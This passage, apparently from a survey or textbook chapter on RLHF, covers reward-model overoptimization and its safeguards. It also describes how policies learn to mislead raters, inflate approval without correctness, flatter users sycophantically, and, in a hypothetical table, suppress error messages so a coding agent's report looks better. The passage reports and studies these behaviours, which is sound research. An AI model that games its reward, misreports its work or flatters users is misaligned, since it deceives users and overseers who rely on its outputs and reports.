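Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed, and nearly all the improvement came from a smaller *b*. Gao and colleagues attribute *b* mostly to responses unlike the training data, and the amount by which *a* falls below the slope of the proxy score to ordinary selection on noise. If that is right, larger reward models are more robust mainly because they extrapolate better.

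More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 improved it substantially.

A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team compared only these two sizes. They also warn that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for systems that are.

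KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning diverges much further to reach the same result. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Since the gold standard was itself a reward model, these curves measure only how far the proxy departs from the model that labeled its training data. One of the published samples illustrates this limit. The question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers by the proxy's score was a sponge, which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, the pattern of overoptimization that the curves describe. But the best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55,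 higher than the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer.

The set-up may also be too easy or too hard in other ways. The proxies and the gold model all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that a proxy wouldn't share with people. The gold model's labels were also always consistent, unlike those of human raters.

### The same curve with human judges

Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had measured a similar curve using human judgments. They trained several summarization policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked raters to compare the results with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Raters liked the summaries more after light optimization. With further optimization, their approval fell short of the reward model's prediction and then declined, until the model's score was negatively correlated with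 what raters preferred. The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point.

The team's final policies were much closer, at 14 and 18 nats, and they were real improvements. Raters preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries. Part of the advantage came from the trained policies writing longer summaries.

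"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 summaries to compare its learned reward models with ROUGE, a standard formula that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The reward models also had flaws, but it took more optimization before those flaws reduced quality.

The project also measured how well the reward model predicted raters' choices before and after optimization. It matched a rater's choice 69.7% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, but only 62.3% of the time on pairs from the policy trained to score well. Agreement between raters also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. Unfamiliar text therefore may not explain the whole drop in the reward model's accuracy, since consistently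 good summaries are harder for both people and the model to tell apart.

### How much do more labels buy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

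√( min(log M, K) )

Their argument treats optimization as choosing among many responses whose values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two ceilings apply. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), whatever the developer knows. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p are suitable answers to any given prompt. The labels reveal nothing about the rest, so the best a policy can do is to pick the best of about 2pM responses, which gives

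gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · log(1 + 2pM) )

The ceiling holds for any way of using the labels, including methods without a reward model, and whether the labels are exact or follow the Bradley–Terry model. Aouad and colleagues prove that a developer can come within a constant factor of it by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses.

The ceiling rises slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With p at 1%, the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations for 100,000 comparisons, 4.5 for 1 million and 4.9 for 10 million. Doubling it from 3.9 to 7.8 would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

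The rule also suggests that K should increase by the same amount as log M, so ten times as many labels allow for only 2.3 more nats of optimization. In best-of-n selection, where K is about log n − 1, that means drawing ten times as many responses. Optimizing less than this wastes information in the labels, while optimizing more risks overoptimization.

The theory assumes that values are independent, which is a weak point. This implies that a label on one response gives no information about any response outside the dataset, but developers train reward models to score new responses. The experiments therefore matter more than they would if the theory's premises were realistic. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested them on 128 new prompts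 with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimization.

With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. With labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of them, the curve still accounted for about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, for example, √M accounted for 80% of the variation, compared with 99% for √(log M).

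The evidence that improvement slows down sharply is therefore strong, at least in this setting, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted the larger proxies better, but only by small margins. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human raters or by training a policy. The experiments instead used best-of-n selection and a calculation that reweights existing responses as an ideally trained policy would.

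When a developer has few labels, a few thousand more can make the difference between a useless reward model and a useful one. But a developer who already has a large dataset can't expect to remove overoptimization by collecting more labels of the same kind. The theory assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their values, so it doesn't cover labels collected where the current reward model is failing.

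### KL penalties

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty in the training objective, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a typical part of RLHF. In practice, the policy receives the reward model's score once, at the end of a response, while the penalty applies at every token. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts and, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, also keeps it from always producing the same kind of output.

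A stronger penalty is associated with less overoptimization, a relation that *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also derives. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early would. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, and the penalty only determined the divergence at which they settled. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The team cautions that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

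A penalty on distance also applies equally to good and bad changes. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain overrated kind of response once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always produces it has moved log 1,000 = 6.9 nats, well below the 14 and 18 nats of the successful summarization policies. With those policies' penalty weight of 0.05, the change increases the penalized reward if the flaw adds more than 0.05 × 6.9 = 0.35 to the score. So the penalty protects well against responses that the starting policy would almost never give, but poorly against flaws that it already produces occasionally.

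Tightening the penalty enough to prevent the policy from exploiting such flaws would also block many useful changes. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes a different way to train reward models, says of divergence limits in general that they reduce exploitation but often leave part of the policy's potential unused.

### Several reward models at once

Another safeguard is an ensemble, a set of reward models that each score every response. Averaging their scores reduces errors that are independent between models. In the opening example, the best of 100 responses was worth 1.8. Choosing it by the average of four models with independent errors would raise that to 2.2. But if half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, four models give only 2.0, and an unlimited number gives barely more.

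A conservative ensemble of reward models penalizes disagreement, for instance by using the lowest score instead of the average. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and give a strange one 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0, but the ordinary answer has the higher minimum, 0.9 against 0.1, so the conservative rule prefers the ordinary answer. If all three models shared the flaw and scored the strange answer around 3, it would win under either rule.

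Experiments reviewed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) found that conservative ensembles of reward models can substantially reduce overoptimization, particularly when labels are noisy. Ensembles held up better when their members differed in pretraining than when they shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate overoptimization, because their members shared some flaws.

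Ensemble members built on the same base model would likely share the leanings that Christian and colleagues traced to base models. The members have also learned from the same raters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes 2022 work in which Gleave and Irving ran into this problem. Disagreement within their ensembles was only weakly related to actual error, and choosing new comparisons where the members disagreed most worked no better than choosing them at random. They blamed this partly on the members' common origin.

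### Fresh labels on the new policy's responses

If a reward model fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, the developer can have raters compare the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model with those comparisons included, and continue optimizing. Stiennon and colleagues did this through four generations of reward models. The first was trained on about 10,800 comparisons, all of summaries by Reddit users or by a model that imitated them. The last was trained on about 64,700. Of the roughly 17,600 comparisons new to that generation, nearly half were between two summaries from the same policy, one of the two that the team had optimized most heavily against the previous reward model.

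The project can't show how much the fresh labels contributed, because the team also cleaned the data and improved the training settings along the way. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. They divide a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and assume that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

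d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

The last term is the benefit of relabelling. It is largest for policies that move far from their starting point and for reward models that extrapolate badly (large b). It grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Relabelling does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise, because each new reward model makes new random errors. The team did not test the formula, and it must fail for very large k because it implies unlimited gains.

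### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

These safeguards all guard against a policy that goes too far. A policy can also fail to get anywhere, even with a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses a policy is likely to give:

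reward variance = ½ · average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

Here y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy to the same prompt x. Reinforcement learning makes responses with above-average scores more probable. If three likely answers score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, their order may be perfect, but the differences are so small that they provide almost no training signal. Accuracy depends only on the order, so it doesn't measure the size of these differences.

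Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is 10 times higher. In a simplified setting, where training can adjust the probability of each response separately, they also show that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost wholly inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only needs to score one good response far above all the others.

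In their main experiment, they treated an existing reward model's scores as the true scores and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. The share of comparisons that came from the policy's own responses ranged from none to all, and the rest came from a public dataset. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

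| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The policy learned much more slowly from the squeezed scores than from less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model could even raise the true score faster than training on the true score itself. But with longer training on a learned model, the true score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is the familiar problem of overoptimization.

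After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because it comes from a handful of models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow. But the table gives a reason to collect fresh labels. The models trained on more of the policy's responses ranked those responses better and separated them more widely. The model trained on none of them scored best of the five on the public dataset, but it was poor at improving the policy and tended to cause overoptimization.

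High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance for every policy raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true score didn't rise to match. Which model worked best also depended on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly identical scores to another's. Multiplying all the scores by ten increases the variance a hundredfold, but it amplifies the random noise in each training step along with the signal, and in preliminary trials it did not change the results.

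Best-of-n selection doesn't have this problem. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that *RewardBench 2* scores predict performance well in best-of-n selection but poorly in PPO training.

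## Does optimization produce better work or only better ratings?

Optimizing against a reward model improves a policy's work only to the extent that raters can tell good responses from bad ones. Beyond that, it improves only the ratings. This would still happen if the reward model predicted its raters perfectly, because it would also reproduce their errors.

Suppose a policy answers 30% of hard questions correctly. Raters approve half of the correct answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, and they all agree about each answer, so they approve 15% + 14% = 29% of what the policy writes. If a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly picks the best of ten answers, raters approve 97% of its picks, but only 51% are correct. Approval has risen by 68 points and correctness by 21. Drawing more answers can't raise correctness above 52%, the share of approved answers that are correct. Reinforcement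 learning can end up higher or lower than that, because it also changes which answers the policy writes. If convincing wrong answers are easier to learn than correct ones, correctness can fall while approval keeps rising.

### What counts as better work?

Code and facts can be checked without asking raters, but people still write the tests and compile the answer keys. Ordinary ratings come from individuals in a hurry, while *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the true standard as one that expert evaluators typically set, without a time limit and often in groups.

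Jokes, poems and consoling messages may have no correct answers to check ratings against. A defender of ratings can say that only people's reactions could make one joke better than another, so if people prefer the optimized jokes, the jokes have improved. On this view, someone who claims that the raters chose the wrong joke is only adding another rating, and a developer who overrules the raters is replacing many people's taste with one person's.

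The best reply is that even verdicts of taste depend on beliefs that can be false. A rater may like a tribute to a dead colleague until they learn that its best anecdote is invented, or enjoy warm praise for a business plan until a bank turns the plan down. In both cases, they would withdraw the verdict by their own standards. On this account, raters can make judgement errors about taste too, and the error is the gap between their quick verdict and the one they would give with more time and the relevant facts.

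A defender of ratings can accept most of this, since the considered verdict is still a human one. People can still disagree about how much time and which facts make a verdict considered, and about who gets to supply those facts, because a skilled persuader can also change a rater's mind. A developer can give raters more time and check which way their verdicts move. If nearly all the switches are from the flattering answer to the blunt one, the quick labels were biased towards flattery, but if switches are equally common in both directions, the labels were only noisy.

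### Testing with the raters who did the training

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. A good result shows that the reward model and the policy fit those people's judgements, but not that the judgements capture what the developer cares about. Training also gives the policy an incentive to exploit quirks in how the raters work.

In one experiment, summarization models trained on 60,000 human judgements mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant opening text. Raters clearly preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by people, but not to a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

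Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons the policy learned to copy. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some raters may also have looked for copied text as a quick check for accuracy. If the instructions explain the copying, the policy did what the developers had asked for. If the quick check explains it, the policy was trained to satisfy a shortcut that raters used to save time. The copied summaries weren't necessarily bad, since copied sentences are usually accurate. But raters didn't prefer the policy to a baseline that does no summarizing, so beating the human-written references was poor evidence that it had learned to summarize.

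### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether RLHF makes a policy better at its task or better at convincing people. In their reading task, the policy answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Both tasks could be checked independently, because readers without a time limit had settled the right answers to the reading questions and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

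For the reading task, the team trained one reward model on people's judgements of answers and arguments from an earlier study, and another on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule imitated the people in a pilot study, who mostly tried a couple of simple tests. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 between two people.

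They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the policy before or after training. Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, but the raters' verdicts changed a great deal. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

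| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, the raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss, though the study counted "unsure" as a rejection, which may have added some errors. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters were affected, with between 71% and 90% in each case making more errors after the policy was trained. The team found that the policy's arguments for wrong answers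 had become more consistent and its faulty programs harder to read.

In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less than under the other rewards. In the reading task, training had not rewarded good explanations, so the policy's arguments were often unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched the programs' correctness.

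### Was the set-up realistic?

The most serious criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that neither reward model in the reading task saw the passage, so neither could tell whether an answer was right. A policy that couldn't find the right answer could still raise its score by arguing well. The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In their reruns, the trained policy picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

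Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena case, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but hid the passages again, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The lack of passages therefore explains most of the original policy's failure to improve, while the older model or the lack of reasoning may explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

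The original team replied that people often can't read everything either, so limited information is part of a realistic evaluation. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these limits, and that a developer would treat them as bugs. They also found that the programming set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

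The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least in the reading task. The human measurements still show what can happen when the reward can't detect correctness. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would accept their policy's remaining wrong answers more readily than before. The run that rewarded correct answers also fits their account poorly if it used the same shortened passages, because the policy could then have learned to answer correctly, but training with the learned reward models didn't achieve this.

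*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a paper on language models' indifference to truth, found that more than 80% of responses received an evaluator's top mark after RLHF, an increase of 48%. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading also became more common. These increases occurred together, but that doesn't establish that the misleading language raised the marks.

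### Raters who see only part of the work

A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, or a quarter of an hour's reading, so a rater with three minutes has to judge from part of the evidence. In theoretical work from 2024, Lang, Foote and others studied raters who understand this. These raters form a belief about what the system did from the part they can see, and judge it by the value they expect. With unlimited labels, the reward model learns this expected value instead of the true one. For any policy,

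average value raters believe in − average true value = overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is how much raters overvalue behaviour, averaged over everything the policy does, and underestimation is the same average for undervaluing. Overestimation minus underestimation equals the value raters believe the policy has minus its true value. Replacing the truly best policy with the one that looks best to raters can't raise the true value or lower the believed value. Unless one policy is best on both counts, this difference must grow, so overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both.

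Suppose a programming agent can work in three ways, and raters see only its final report.

| What the agent does | True value | Value raters believe in |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the fault and reports a remaining problem | 7 | 6 |
| Fixes slightly less and documents every step | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Suppresses the error messages | 4 | 8 |

Training on these raters' judgements favours suppressing the error messages, which makes the raters overestimate the work more. Lang and others call this deceptive inflation, though it doesn't require any intent to deceive. If the agent can't suppress messages, training favours documenting every step. The raters then no longer undervalue the work, but documenting it to reassure them reduces its real value by half a point. Lang and others call this overjustification.

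When answers are either right or wrong and raters are always sure, overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. If half the answers in the Chatbot Arena case were wrong, that share rose from about 23% to 35%. The theorem establishes the direction of the pressure, but not how often real systems exploit it. Lang and Forré propose modeling raters' beliefs to try to remove the pressure at its source.

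### How a taste for agreement reaches the policy

Raters who can see everything can also misjudge a response because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when the view is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether preference labels encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views.

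A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful responses.

Optimization can magnify a six-point preference for agreement. A 56% chance of being chosen corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. If the starting policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement always adds 0.24 to the score, then the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 endorses it 83% of the time.

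Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let p be the starting policy's chance of agreeing with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. The ideal policy's chance of agreeing then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a policy that initially almost never agrees with the falsehood is hard to corrupt. With the same score gap and penalty, a starting rate of 1 in 1,000 rises only to about 1 in 90.

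Very weak optimization increases agreement only if agreeing responses have a higher average score than corrections. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correction must therefore be positive. The average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose a policy can give ten equally likely agreeing responses or one correction. Raters choose nine of the ten over the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so very weak optimization slightly reduces agreement. Stronger optimization increases it, because the policy learns to avoid the terrible response and keep giving the other nine. From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 37% with β = 1 and to 96% with β = 0.1.

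Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set made the selected answer more sycophantic, and on the others it made it less so. Optimization can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters rewarded. The policy was more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before it.

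Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed results. As they optimized responses against the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second scorer from the same reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n selection with this scorer gave more truthful responses, so the reward model could distinguish at least some true answers from agreeable ones, but its ordinary scores gave truth too little weight.

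The reason raters would favour agreement is less clear. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when one person both writes the prompt and judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, because that person's misconceptions affect both the prompt and the judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cautions against blaming the labels too broadly. Across Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and a third dataset, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

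Asking users to report a model's bias may not help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more than other models and rated them less biased. In other experiments it reviews, talking to an agreeable model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. So a user's verdict after long use could be worse than a quick one.

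### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

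The usual tests didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the company went by the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

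In this case, ratings from real users improved, but OpenAI concluded that its product had got worse. The faults included encouraging rash decisions, which users might well regret on reflection. The objection to hasty verdicts therefore applies here too, as a reply to anyone who defends the ratings by saying that OpenAI overruled its users' taste.

The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the system used memory and newer data. OpenAI gives only an early assessment of how the changes combined. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for users' feedback has misled people in real products, but they distinguish it from training on hired raters. A hired rater can follow instructions to check facts, while a user may press thumbs-up just because the answer was pleasing. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and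 block a release over poor behaviour even when user tests look good.

### Evidence that the work improves

The rerun by Chandna and colleagues also provides some of the clearest evidence of a real gain. Their reward model was trained on votes on general chats, without labels showing which answers about the passages were right. Optimizing against it still raised accuracy by 23 points on an independent answer key. The Atari programs of Ibarz and colleagues also made real gains in the games' own scores.

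Evidence from new raters is more common but weaker. Ouyang and colleagues found that people who had supplied no training labels preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training raters did. This answers part of Ziegler and colleagues' warning, because the policy can't have succeeded just by exploiting the training raters' quirks, but it could still have exploited weaknesses that most people share. In Wen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena case, the readers also hadn't supplied the votes that trained the reward model, and they approved more of the trained policy's answers even though those answers were no more accurate.

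The case for expecting real gains rests on Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is often easier than doing. The programming task suggests how much imperfect judges can help. Before training, about 35% of the policy's programs were correct, and raters misjudged 31% of them. The raters' verdicts were still informative, even though rejecting every program would have been wrong only slightly more often, 35% of the time. If they accepted 30% of all wrong programs, as they did in the measured subset, they must have accepted about 66% of the correct ones. About 54% of the programs they approved would then be correct, so a reward model that copied these raters faithfully could raise the success rate from 35% to 54% just by selecting among the policy's programs.

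The same raters became less useful after training changed the programs they judged. The advantage of judging over producing therefore depends on which mistakes the policy makes, not only on the task. Optimization reduces the mistakes that raters catch and leaves the ones they miss.

### Better verdicts

Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive. At three minutes each, 39,000 judgements take about 1,950 hours. At fifteen minutes each, enough to read the whole passage, they take 9,750 hours, so a developer with a fixed budget could collect only a fifth as many labels. That may be worthwhile, because under the rule that Aouad and colleagues propose, the achievable gain depends only weakly on the number of labels. If 1% of the labelled responses are suitable for any given prompt, the gain would fall by about 13%.

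Raters also need tools, and the reward model needs the same information they had. The Skywork-V2 raters had tools, but language models labelled most of that project's data, so its good results on checked answers don't show how much the tools contributed. The 2026 rerun of the reading task is better evidence for the value of information, because there was little learning without the passages and a large improvement once they were restored.

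Researchers have also tried using AI systems to help raters judge, by having the systems split a task into smaller parts, write tests, criticize answers or debate each other. Wen and colleagues note that most of this work has not tested whether such help lets raters catch subtle, misleading errors.

A critic can help raters even if it is often wrong. Suppose 35% of programs are correct, and raters accept 66% of the correct ones and 48% of the wrong ones. Then 43% of the programs they accept are correct. If a critic exposes half of the wrong programs they would have accepted, but also leads them to reject a fifth of the correct ones they would have accepted, that share rises to 54%. But if developers train the critic on raters' approval too, it learns to write persuasive criticisms, which aren't always true.

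Attempts to detect misleading outputs from a model's internal activations haven't worked so far. Wen and colleagues tested one such method. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the policy trained with RLHF.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a response endorses a false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing on a prompt is β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. When agreement always adds 0.24 to the score, this penalty is 0.24. The developer needs to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, and a policy under strong optimization may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The team hasn't tested this penalty, though they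 cite earlier experiments in which a simpler one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

Where a program can check the result, developers can leave raters' verdicts out of the reward. The comparison by Wen and colleagues supports this, since correctness rose and raters were misled less. But the policy is rewarded only for what the check covers. In the reading task, the check covered the answer but not the argument, and the arguments stayed poor. The main programming experiment also used an automatic check, whether a program passed the two simplest tests, and the policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.
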